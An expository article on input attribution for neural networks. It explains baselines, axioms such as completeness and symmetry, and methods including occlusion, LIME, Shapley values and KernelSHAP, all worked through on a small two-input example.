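# Input attribution for neural networks: what the scores mean, how they are computed, and whether they depend on the output being explained

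## What does it mean for an input feature to matter to a prediction?

Input attribution methods are used to explain the predictions of machine learning models. A method takes a trained model and one input and returns a numerical score for each part of the input, which should express how much that part mattered to the prediction. These parts, or input features, can be the pixels or patches of an image, the words or word pieces of a text, or the columns of a table. Researchers usually display the scores for images as a coloured overlay, called a heatmap or saliency map, and the scores for text as highlighted words.

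Such scores are useful partly because a model can be right for the wrong reasons. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) points out that high measured accuracy may come from artifacts in the data, and recommends explanation as part of checking a model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recounts a well-known case in which a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If the wolves in the test images also stand on snow, accuracy will not reveal the problem, but a heatmap concentrated on the snow might.

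Explanations of this kind are local, meaning they concern one prediction rather than the model's general behaviour. They are also post-hoc, because they explain an existing model without changing it. The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to build a model that people can follow directly, such as a small decision tree.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) brings together three uses of the word "attribution". Input attribution measures how the parts of one input influence the output. Data attribution measures how individual training examples shaped the model's behaviour. Component attribution measures what internal parts, such as single neurons, contribute to the output.

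### The parts of a network

A neural network is a stack of layers. In the simplest design, each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

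p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The division makes each probability depend on every logit, so the probability of "cat" can rise when the logit for "dog" falls, even if the logit for "cat" stays the same. It also means that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that logits therefore have no absolute scale.

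The gradient of an output with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network. Training also uses this algorithm to adjust the weights, which stay fixed during attribution.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called its embedding. A gradient therefore has many entries per token, so getting one score per token requires combining them.

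Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, or representation, for each token and revises it in every layer. In the attention step, one of two steps in each layer, the layer computes a set of attention weights a_ij for each token i. These weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and determine how much token i draws on each token j. The layer also multiplies each token j's representation by a learned matrix to obtain its value vector v_j. The update for token i is the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij v_j, multiplied by another learned matrix. A layer usually runs several such operations, called attention heads, in parallel. Token j's contribution depends on both its attention weight and its value vector, so a large weight on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing.

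The feedforward step then transforms each token's representation separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. Both steps add their update to the existing representation rather than overwriting it. This addition, called the residual connection, lets a token's earlier content reach later layers along with the updates.

A language model computes the logits for the next token from the final-layer representation at the last position. Many transformers that classify text or images instead use a classification token, an extra token that doesn't represent any word or image patch. It collects information from the other tokens through attention, and the model computes the class logits from the token's final representation.

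### The linear case

For one class of models there is little dispute about what the scores should be. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results: f(x) = b + Σ w_i x_i. To say what a feature contributed, one first needs a point of comparison, called the baseline, which stands for the feature being absent. If the baseline is x′, then

f(x) − f(x′) = Σ w_i (x_i − x′_i)

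The change in the output is a sum of terms, one per feature, and each term depends only on its own feature. The natural score for a feature is its weight times its change from its baseline value.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts total capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000. With a baseline of zero, the first investment accounts for $105,000 of this and the second for $10,000.

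The linear rule also follows from more general requirements. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, examine three that recur in the literature. The scores should add up to the change in the output from the baseline; a feature that never affects the output should receive zero; and the scores for a weighted sum of models should be the same weighted sum of their scores. The linear model is a sum of pieces w_1 x_1, w_2 x_2 and so on. Each piece depends on only one feature, so that feature must receive the whole change in that piece, w_i (x_i − x′_i), and every other feature receives zero. Adding the scores for all the pieces gives the linear rule.

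This argument does not depend on the pieces being straight lines, so it also holds for a model of the form g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2), however curved the two functions are. With curved functions, though, there is no longer a single weight to multiply by. For example, the one-input function min(1, x) rises by 1 when x moves from 0 to 2. Its slope is 1 near the start and 0 at the end point, so multiplying the slope by the change in x gives either 2 or 0. The correct attribution is 1, because x is the only feature and must receive all the credit for the rise.

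The deeper difficulty arises when features interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure what each contributed by counting his bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be a meaningless way to divide the credit between them. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to their parts in a single event.

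Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, where researchers had switched from dividing up a person's height to dividing up its deviation from the population average. He objected that the result then depends on which population one studies. Measuring from a baseline has a similar drawback, since a different baseline can produce different scores. It also doesn't remove the interaction between features, so an attribution method can divide a joint effect among them only by using a convention that somebody has to choose and defend.

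How much this matters depends on the model. Ancona and colleagues proved that five widely used methods, built on different principles, give the same scores when the model is linear. They also found the methods equivalent on a very shallow network that judged the sentiment of film reviews, apparently because each word contributed to the output regardless of its context. Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that, for smooth models, any method that meets the three requirements and a continuity condition stays within a certain distance of the gradient times the change from the baseline. That distance grows with the curvature of the model, so the guarantee is weak for a model that bends sharply. They consider the requirements themselves too restrictive in general, and observe that researchers have not agreed on what a correct explanation is.

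### A running example

A very small model is enough to show the problem, and later sections return to it. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two outputs:

A = min(1, x1 + x2)

B = x1 − x2

The input to explain is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so removing an input means setting it to 0. This gives four combinations to consider.

| x1 | x2 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
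| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Output B is linear, so by the rule above, x1 contributed +1 and x2 contributed −1. Both inputs mattered, even though their contributions add up to zero, which is also B's value at the baseline.

It is harder to say how much x1 matters to output A, because removing either input alone leaves A at 1, while removing both takes it to 0. Output A adapts an illustration from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. A network can compute it with a single ReLU, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

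One defensible answer is that x1 did not matter, because A would have been 1 without it. The same is true of x2, so nothing accounts for the rise from 0 to 1. Another answer is that x1 mattered fully, because it can raise A from 0 to 1 on its own. The same is true of x2, so the two contributions add up to 2, although A rose by only 1. A third answer gives each input half. The contributions then add up to 1, but no row of the table corresponds to this split, because adding or removing a single input always changes A by 0 or 1.

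Some researchers treat equal credit as the right answer. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) sets up the same situation inside a trained network, using optimisation to construct two features that each produce the full output alone and add nothing when the other is present. It holds that a good explanation should attribute the output equally to both. That seems reasonable, but equality alone doesn't determine the scores, since both could be zero or both could be one. Each feature gets a half only if the scores must also add up to the change in the output.

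*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports that flat regions like this one also occur in Inception, a large image classifier. The experiment scaled images up from black to full intensity, and the score for most of them levelled off at around a fifth of full intensity. The logit of the top class levelled off as well, so the flattening is not due only to softmax, which squashes large values. This shows that a real network can be almost flat at the input one wants to explain. Because the experiment scaled all pixels together, it does not show that particular pairs of features can substitute for each other as x1 and x2 do.

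### Three questions behind one phrase

Much of the disagreement about A comes from the phrase "how much did it matter", which people use for at least three different questions.

One question is what would change the output. For B at (1, 1), raising x1 or lowering x2 would increase it. For A, changing x1 alone between 0 and 1 has no effect. This question concerns alternatives to the actual input, and its answer can differ sharply from an explanation of the actual output. In the investment example, the next dollar should go into the second investment, which returns about ten times as much, although the first supplied most of the capital. For a network that detects cars, Montavon and colleagues distinguish asking what makes an image more or less a car from asking what makes it a car.

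*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a classifier that correctly labels a picture of a rooster standing partly behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels to show more of the rooster would probably raise the score, so a measure of sensitivity may highlight the flowers, even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes, however, that in many applications people want to know how to alter the inputs to reach a desired outcome, rather than why the model gave the original one.

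Even then, the change is to the model's input, and not necessarily to the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) warns against confusing the two. Suppose a hospital model predicts a longer stay for patients with more prescriptions. Deleting a prescription from the record will shorten the predicted stay, but it will not make the patient healthier.

A different question is what share of the output to credit to each feature. Answering it requires two choices that the model does not determine. The first is the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and they use a blank background for handwritten digits and typical letter frequencies or shuffled sequences for DNA. The second is how to divide what the features produced jointly. Wang and colleagues describe this problem as underdetermined, since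 there are as many unknown scores as features and only one prediction to constrain them. For A, requiring the two scores to add up to 1 allows a half each, but it also allows 1 and 0, or 3 and −2. Further principles can narrow the choice, but Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that researchers should report the assumptions along with the scores.

The remaining question is which parts of the input reached the representation from which the model computes its output. This question makes most sense for transformers, where the final representation of the last token or the classification token combines information from many positions. Ferrando and colleagues describe methods that measure this combining, called context mixing, layer by layer. These methods trace how information from the input reaches that representation, but information that reaches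 it doesn't necessarily affect a given output, because the final weights may filter out part of it or two contributions may cancel.

Suppose the small model first copies x1 and x2 into a hidden layer and then computes both A and B from it. Both inputs reach that layer in full, whether we are explaining A or B. But removing x2 would leave A at 1 and raise B from 0 to 1.

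## What kind of mathematical object is an attribution method?

Attribution methods disagree about what it means for a feature to matter, but most of them have the same outward form. Each takes a function f, which turns an input with d features into a single number, and the input x that someone wants to explain. Many also take a baseline x′. The method returns a vector of d scores, one per feature:

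A(f, x, x′) = (A_1, A_2, ..., A_d)

Mathematicians call such a rule a functional because one of its arguments is a function. The definite integral is an example: it takes a curve and returns the area under it. Strictly, a functional returns one number, so an attribution method consists of d functionals, one for each feature. Because the method receives all of f, not only its value at x, it can run f on other inputs or measure its slopes. It may therefore give different scores for two models that make the same prediction for x.

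In the running example, three simple functionals produce the three answers to how much x1 mattered. The removal rule subtracts the output without x1 from the full output, f(1, 1) − f(0, 1). The addition rule subtracts the output with neither input from the output with x1 alone, f(1, 0) − f(0, 0). The averaging rule takes the mean of the two. For output A, min(1, x1 + x2), they give x1 scores of 0, 1 and 1/2 respectively. For output B, x1 − x2, all three give x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of −1.

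### The baseline as an argument

Authors differ on whether the baseline x′ belongs in the definition of an attribution method. *CAUSE* (Zhang, Panum and colleagues, 2020) makes it a required argument, so a score always measures a contribution relative to x′. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a method as a mapping from f and x alone, then adds that many methods also require a baseline. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) also leaves the baseline out of the definition and introduces it only in the formulas for particular methods.

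The shorter definition still holds, because some methods, such as taking the gradient at x, use no baseline, and any other method becomes a mapping from f and x once someone fixes the baseline. But it makes the choice of baseline easy to overlook. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up slopes between baseline and input, gives each feature 1/2. With the same model and input but the baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, because only x2 differs from its baseline value.

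A baseline is also hard to avoid if the scores must add up to a specified total. Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that scores cannot always add up to f(x) if features that the model ignores must receive zero. A constant model is enough to show this. If a model outputs 5 for every input, it ignores all its features, so every score must be zero and the scores cannot add up to 5.

The definitions also differ on how to read a score. In *CAUSE*, a score is a contribution, which can be negative. Fel treats a higher score as a sign of greater importance and a lower one as a sign that the feature may be dispensable. That reading does not suit signed scores. For output B, x2 has the lowest score, −1, but removing it changes B from 0 to 1, as large a change as removing x1 causes.

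### Where the target enters

A classifier or a language model returns many numbers, while f returns only one. Before anyone can apply the definition, they have to choose the target, the number that the scores should explain. If F is the network and t is a function that computes one number from its outputs, then

f(x) = t(F(x))

For a classifier, t usually returns the logit of one class, but it could also return the difference between two logits. In the running example, F returns the pair (A, B), and choosing A gives a different function to explain than choosing B, even though the network and the input stay the same.

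Language models allow more choices of f, because their output is usually a sequence of tokens. In the library that Miglani and colleagues describe, a user can supply a piece of text, and f is then the log-probability that the model continues the prompt with that text. This is the sum of the log-probabilities of the text's tokens. If the user supplies no text, the library uses the model's most likely continuation. Users can also define f themselves, for example as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is.

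Their demonstration uses a prompt about a lawyer called Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and measures how parts of the prompt affected the interests the model listed for him. The city's score was 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking, so we can't say how much the city mattered without specifying the output. A single prompt is little evidence of what the model associates with Florida in general.

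Sometimes even one output is not a single number. The model in *CAUSE* predicts future events from a history of past ones, such as a patient's diagnoses and prescriptions. For each type of event, it returns a rate that varies over time. Zhang, Panum and colleagues chose the rate accumulated between one event and the next as their target. Their baseline keeps the times of all past events but blanks out their types. They also require the method to give zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, so all the credit goes to the types of the events and none to their timing. With a different target or baseline, the method would have answered a different question about the same model.

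### Functions and networks

Two networks with different layers and weights can compute the same function f, meaning that they return the same output for every input. A functional of f must give both networks the same scores, because it receives the same arguments for each. Researchers call this property implementation invariance. It follows from the definition above, although they usually list it as a separate requirement that a good method should meet.

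Some authors define attribution methods in terms of the function f that a network computes, even when the methods also depend on the network's internal layers. *CAUSE* defines every attribution method as a functional of f, and then reports that DeepLIFT, which passes scores backward through a network's layers, lacks implementation invariance. Taken literally, the two statements conflict, because DeepLIFT is not a functional of f if its scores depend on the layers. Fel likewise writes Grad-CAM as a mapping from f and x, but Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from feature maps, the grids of activations inside an image network, and f alone does not determine these.

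A more accurate signature for such methods is A(N, t, x, x′), where N is the network itself, including its architecture and weights. Methods that read attention weights or activations also need N.

Output B is a small example. Let token 1 have the embedding (x1, 0) and token 2 the embedding (0, x2). A single attention head computes the output as a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2, where v_1 and v_2 are the tokens' values and the attention weights a_1 and a_2 depend only on the tokens' positions. The head calculates each value from the token's embedding (u, w), using the same formula for both tokens.

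| | Attention weights | Formula for the value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2u − 2w | x1 − x2 |
| Network Q | 0.9 and 0.1 | (10/9)u − 10w | x1 − x2 |

Both networks compute B exactly, so their outputs are the same on every input. A method that uses attention weights as scores still gives 0.5 and 0.5 for P but 0.9 and 0.1 for Q. The removal rule gives 1 and −1 for both.

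A method that takes the network as an argument can produce such disagreement, but doesn't have to. In this example, multiplying each attention weight by its value removes the difference, since the products are x1 and −x2 in both networks. Similarly, suppose we double the weights and bias that feed into a ReLU and halve its outgoing weights. The activation doubles while the network's output stays the same, so a method that uses raw activations gives different scores. Grad-CAM's scores don't change, because it multiplies activations by gradients, and the gradient halves when the activation doubles.

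Conversely, a method defined as a functional of f may not quite be one in software. The function f(x) = x has a slope of 1 everywhere, and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is the same function. But ReLU has no slope at 0, so standard software sets the slope there to 0. Backpropagation through the second version therefore returns 0 at x = 0 instead of 1.

Whether implementation invariance is desirable depends on the question. For someone who wants to know how a model responds to its inputs, P and Q are the same model and should receive the same scores. A researcher who wants to know how a particular network carries information from input to output is asking about N, and two networks that do this differently could reasonably receive different scores.

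### The axioms

The signature alone permits any rule, including one that returns random numbers fixed in advance. Researchers restrict the choice with axioms, which are properties that the scores must have for every function, input and baseline. The axioms' names vary between papers, and the table gives the most common ones.

| Axiom | What it requires | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
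| Completeness, or efficiency | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) | The removal and addition rules, whose scores for output A add up to 0 and 2 instead of 1 |
| Null player, dummy or sensitivity-(b) | If changing feature i never changes f, at any input, its score is 0 | Attention weights as scores, since a token can have a large weight even if its value is always zero |
| Linearity | The scores for αf + βg are α times the scores for f plus β times the scores for g | Absolute values of gradients, which are the same for f and for −f |
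| Symmetry | If swapping features i and j never changes f, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, their scores are equal | Adding the features in a fixed order and crediting each with the change it makes, which gives x1 all of output A and x2 none |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function receive the same scores | Attention weights as scores, as networks P and Q show |

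The null player axiom covers only features that have no effect anywhere. Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that a local version, covering features that have no effect near the input being explained, contradicts completeness. For example, output A is flat around (1, 1), so a local axiom would give both x1 and x2 a score of zero, but completeness requires their scores to add up to 1.

The symmetry axiom likewise applies only when the two features have equal values. For example, swapping the features in the model x1 + x2 never changes its output. But at the input (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, a complete and linear method that gives ignored features zero has to assign 5 to x1 and 1 to x2. If a stronger axiom required equal scores whenever the function is symmetric, both scores would have to be 3. Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that this stronger axiom is incompatible with the first three axioms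 in the table if the models being explained include simple step functions.

Many papers list another axiom, sensitivity-(a). If x and x′ differ in only one feature, and f gives them different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this test on min(1, x) from the previous section, because the function is flat at x = 2. Sarpong and Commey derive sensitivity-(a) from completeness. The derivation also needs the rule from *CAUSE* that a feature equal to its baseline value receives zero. Without that rule, a method could satisfy completeness by giving all the credit to a feature that hadn't changed.

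Completeness and symmetry determine the scores for output A, but in general the axioms allow more than one set of scores. For f = x1²·x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 2/3 and x2 a score of 1/3, because the output is more sensitive to x1 along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value, which for two features is the averaging rule, gives each 1/2, because neither feature produces anything without the other. Both methods satisfy all five axioms. Some theorems identify one or the other as the unique solution, but each relies on a further assumption, such as how to remove a feature or which family of methods to consider.

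The axioms also do little to ensure that scores are informative. A method that gives every feature a score of zero, for every model, satisfies four of the five. It violates only completeness, which constrains just the sum of the scores.

### What the definition leaves open

None of this defines importance. *CAUSE* says that a score "measures the contribution" of a feature but gives no formula for contribution. Fel acknowledges that everything depends on how one defines "importance". Three recent frameworks are attempts to make the choice of definition explicit.

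Taimeskhanov and Garreau begin with models so simple that, in their view, we can be confident about the scores. These models are indicator functions, which output 1 when the input lies inside a certain box and 0 otherwise. With two features that range from 0 to 1, the box is a rectangle. They give x1 a positive score if its value lies within the rectangle's horizontal extent. The size of the score is the rectangle's height, because a tall rectangle covers most values of x2, so whether the input falls inside depends mainly on x1. They score x2 the same way, using the rectangle's vertical extent for the sign and its width for the size.

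Next they approximate any continuous model by a fine grid of such rectangles, each multiplied by the model's output there. If the method is linear, its scores for the whole model are the sums of its scores for these scaled rectangles. As the grid becomes finer, the score for x1 approaches the model's average output when x1 keeps its value and x2 varies over its whole range.

This result is easy to interpret, but it violates the null player axiom. For the model f = x1, which ignores x2, the score for x2 is the average of x1 over its range, or 1/2, rather than 0. Taimeskhanov and Garreau accept this because linearity is the only usual axiom they keep. Giving the boxes other scores leads to other methods. They show that any linear method that meets a continuity condition computes each score as a weighted sum of the model's outputs, with positive and negative weights spread over the input space,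 so choosing a method means choosing the weights. The removal rule for x1, for example, puts a weight of +1 on (1, 1) and −1 on (0, 1).

The continuity condition requires models with almost identical outputs to receive almost identical scores. Gradients do not meet this condition, because adding a very fine ripple to a model can change its gradients greatly while hardly changing its outputs. Gradient methods therefore fall outside this framework.

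*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) starts from the removal of features instead. In its framework, an attribution method takes a function f and a group of features S, and returns a new function that gives the group's score at any input. Defining a method requires choosing the behaviour to explain, such as the model's output or its error; a set of removal operators, which turn f into a function that no longer depends on the removed features; and coefficients for combining the results into one score. The removal rule uses the coefficient +1 for the intact model and −1 for the model without the feature.

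Removal operators also split f into pieces, one for each group of features. The piece for a group is f with all other features removed, minus the pieces for every smaller group within it. The pieces add up to f, and each depends only on the features in its own group. Gevaert and Saeys proved that every decomposition with these two properties corresponds to some way of removing features.

For output A at (1, 1), where removing a feature means replacing it with 0, the pieces for x1 alone and x2 alone are each 1. The joint piece is −1, because the two single pieces add up to 2 while A is only 1. The three rules disagree because they treat the joint piece differently. The addition rule leaves it out, so each feature scores 1. The removal rule adds all of it to each feature's score, so each scores 0. The averaging rule adds half of it to each, so each scores 1/2. Output B has a joint piece of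 0, so all three rules agree.

The pieces depend on how the method removes a feature. It can average the model's output over the values the missing feature is likely to take, given the remaining features, instead of substituting a fixed value. Gevaert and Saeys apply this to the model f = x1, with two features correlated in the data. Knowing x2 helps to predict x1, so it changes the expected output. At the input (0, 1), x2 receives a Shapley value half the size of the correlation, even though the model never uses x2.

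Shapley values satisfy the null player axiom here only in a technical sense, because once features are removed using the data, x2 is no longer a null player in the calculation that the axiom applies to. Gevaert and Saeys therefore propose separate axioms about the model itself, which this method fails, but they do not conclude that the method is wrong. Some users may want to see a feature's indirect connection with the output, and others will want to see only what the model uses. Either way, the scores now depend on the data distribution as well as on f, x and x′, so the distribution is another argument of the method.

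Sarpong and Commey use five choices to describe more kinds of method. The value function defines the model's output when only some of the features are present. The reference is the baseline, and the path is the route from it to the input, for methods that add up slopes along the way. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method tries when it samples around x. The conservation rule determines how a method that passes relevance backward divides it at each layer. Most methods involve only some of these choices, and two methods can disagree because they differ in just one.

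The list works better as a checklist than as a definition. Its choices overlap, since a value function that replaces missing features with fixed values already contains a reference. The list omits the target because Sarpong and Commey take f to be the logit of a chosen class from the start. It also combines methods with different signatures, since a conservation rule operates on the layers of a network, while a value function or a path needs only f. It has no entry for methods that trace how attention mixes tokens. Those methods do not fit the other two frameworks either, because they take the network as their argument and do not have to remove features.

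## How do methods that perturb the input assign scores?

A perturbation-based method changes or removes some input features, runs the model again and compares the outputs. It needs no access to weights or gradients, so it works for any model the user can run. The removal, addition and averaging rules from the previous section are small examples. Two features give only four combinations to try, but each additional feature doubles the number. Methods differ in which combinations they run and how they turn the results into scores.

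### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one part of the input at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out whether an image classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was covered but the ball was visible, the classifier's most probable label became "tennis ball".

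The score for feature i is the full output minus the output without that feature:

a_i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Occlusion applies the removal rule, so it gives (0, 0) for output A of the running example, min(1, x1 + x2), as if the model had ignored its input. The same can happen with real data. If a review says twice that a film was wonderful, deleting either sentence may barely change the model's output. Deleting both would reveal their effect, so the scores depend on how large a piece is removed.

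### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes several parts at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text and images:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. A mask z then has a 1 for every part to keep and a 0 for every part to remove.
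2. Draw many random masks, choosing first how many parts to keep and then which ones.
3. Build the input for each mask, for example by greying out the removed patches, and run the model on it.
4. Give each result a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered input and the original, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear function to the results by choosing the coefficients that minimise Σ π(z) (f(z) − b_0 − Σ b_i z_i)².

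The coefficient b_i is the score for part i. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the explanation short by allowing only a fixed number of nonzero coefficients.

For output A, the four masks give the values 0, 1, 1 and 1, and no linear function matches all four. If each removal halves a mask's weight and there is no limit on coefficients, the best fit is 4/9 + z1/3 + z2/3, so each input scores 1/3. The scores approach the occlusion answer of 0 as the weights fall off more steeply, and they are 1/2 if all masks count equally. They therefore depend on σ, which the user chooses. The scores also need not add up to the change in the output. With the halving weights, they add up to 2/3, while the output changes by 1.

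In one experiment, LIME revealed a problem with a text classifier that was 94% accurate at telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The highest-scoring words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were about atheism.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limitations of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", removing patches will not reveal the reason, because the tint covers the whole image. A linear function may also fit badly if the model is highly nonlinear near the input, but users can measure how well the function fits the model's outputs on the sampled inputs and report this with the scores.

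### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people taking part. In attribution, the features are the participants, and a value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. One starts with no features, adds them one at a time in some order, and credits each with the change it causes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

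φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features of S come before i. With three features, this weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. The second bracket is the change from adding i to S.

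With two features, the formula reduces to the averaging rule. Output A has the subset values v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 1. Each input adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2).

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom for every value function. These are the axioms from the previous section, applied to v instead of f. Two features are now symmetric if they add the same amount to every set, and a feature is a null player if it adds nothing to any set.

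Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. Any value function that is zero when no features are present is a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which equals 1 when every feature in a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. For each simple function, features outside the group score zero by the null player axiom, and those in the group share the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. By linearity, the scores for the original function are the same weighted sum of these simple scores. This is why each input gets half of output A's joint piece.

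Integrated Gradients satisfies similar axioms but can give different scores, as it does for x1²·x2. The scores can differ because Shapley's axioms apply to the value function v, which gives only the outputs for subsets, while Integrated Gradients also uses f at points between the baseline and the input. The Shapley value is therefore unique only for a given value function.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that the same scores are the only ones that meet a different set of requirements. The scores must add up correctly, be zero for absent features, and be consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as before, that feature's score must not fall.

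### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee call Shapley values of a model's output SHAP values, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They proved that LIME's regression yields exactly these values if one drops the limit on coefficients and gives each mask that keeps the features in S the weight

w(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

Here C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. A mask that keeps nine has the same weight as one that keeps one, whereas LIME gives more weight to masks closer to the full input.

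The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the linear function must match both exactly. For output A, this requires b_0 = 0 and b_1 + b_2 = 1. The two remaining masks each have the value 1, so the fit would be perfect if both coefficients were 1. But the coefficients must add up to 1, so the best fit is 1/2 each.

KernelSHAP estimates the scores by fitting this regression to a sample of masks. Another method samples random orders of the features, adds the features one by one in each order, and averages the change in the model's output when each feature is added. These estimates are correct on average, but a single one can be far off, and halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than this method for similar accuracy.

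### Three choices behind every method

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing methods by the three choices that Gevaert and Saeys later formalised: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effects. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods this way.

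The choice of summary alone can change the scores considerably. The table shows the scores that four summaries give for output A when removed inputs are set to 0. RISE, a method for images, averages the output over random masks that keep the feature.

| Method | Summary | Scores for output A |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Effect of removing each feature alone | (0, 0) |
| LIME, if each removal halves the weight | Weighted linear fit | (1/3, 1/3) |
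| KernelSHAP, with all masks | Shapley value | (1/2, 1/2) |
| RISE | Average output when the feature is present | (1, 1) |

RISE does not subtract the model's average output with the feature absent. If the model had a third input that it ignored, RISE would therefore give that input a score of 3/4, the average of 0, 1, 1 and 1. RISE scores can still rank features within one image, but a positive score does not mean that the model used the feature.

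The target is the behaviour being measured, so the same four runs of the small model can be used to explain either A or B. Covert and colleagues note that the target can be almost any number computed during the run, including the activation of a hidden unit. It can also be the model's error, if the correct answer is available. In that case, a feature that makes the prediction more accurate scores highly, even if it lowers the probability of the predicted class.

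Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image with a grey square and measured the effect on two targets, a hidden feature map and the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a car, the feature map responded most strongly to the text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. Each heatmap was correct for its own target. A later section considers which output to explain.

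### What does it mean to remove a feature?

Most models need a complete input, so a method has to replace a removed feature with something. The simplest option is a fixed value, such as zero, grey or the feature's average. But if the feature already has that value, the replacement changes nothing. For example, putting a grey square over a grey wall has no effect, even if the classifier relies on the wall.

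Blurring part of an image avoids sharp edges but leaves large shapes, such as mountains, recognisable. Covert and colleagues therefore argue that blurring does not fully remove the information. In text, deleting a word shortens the input and shifts every later token. Replacing it with a mask token keeps the positions the same, but only models trained with such a token have learned to treat it as a gap. Methods can also remove information inside the network. For example, value zeroing sets a token's value vector to zero.

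Other methods draw replacement values from data and average the resulting outputs. There are two main ways to do this. In the formulas, x_S contains the known features, X is a random example from the data, and X_rest contains X's values for the removed features.

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional version, which many papers call marginal, draws values for the removed features without regard to the known ones. The conditional version draws them only from cases that match the known ones. If a patient is six years old and the method removes height, interventional removal can insert an adult's height, while conditional removal inserts only the heights of six-year-olds. The two value functions are the same if the features are independent.

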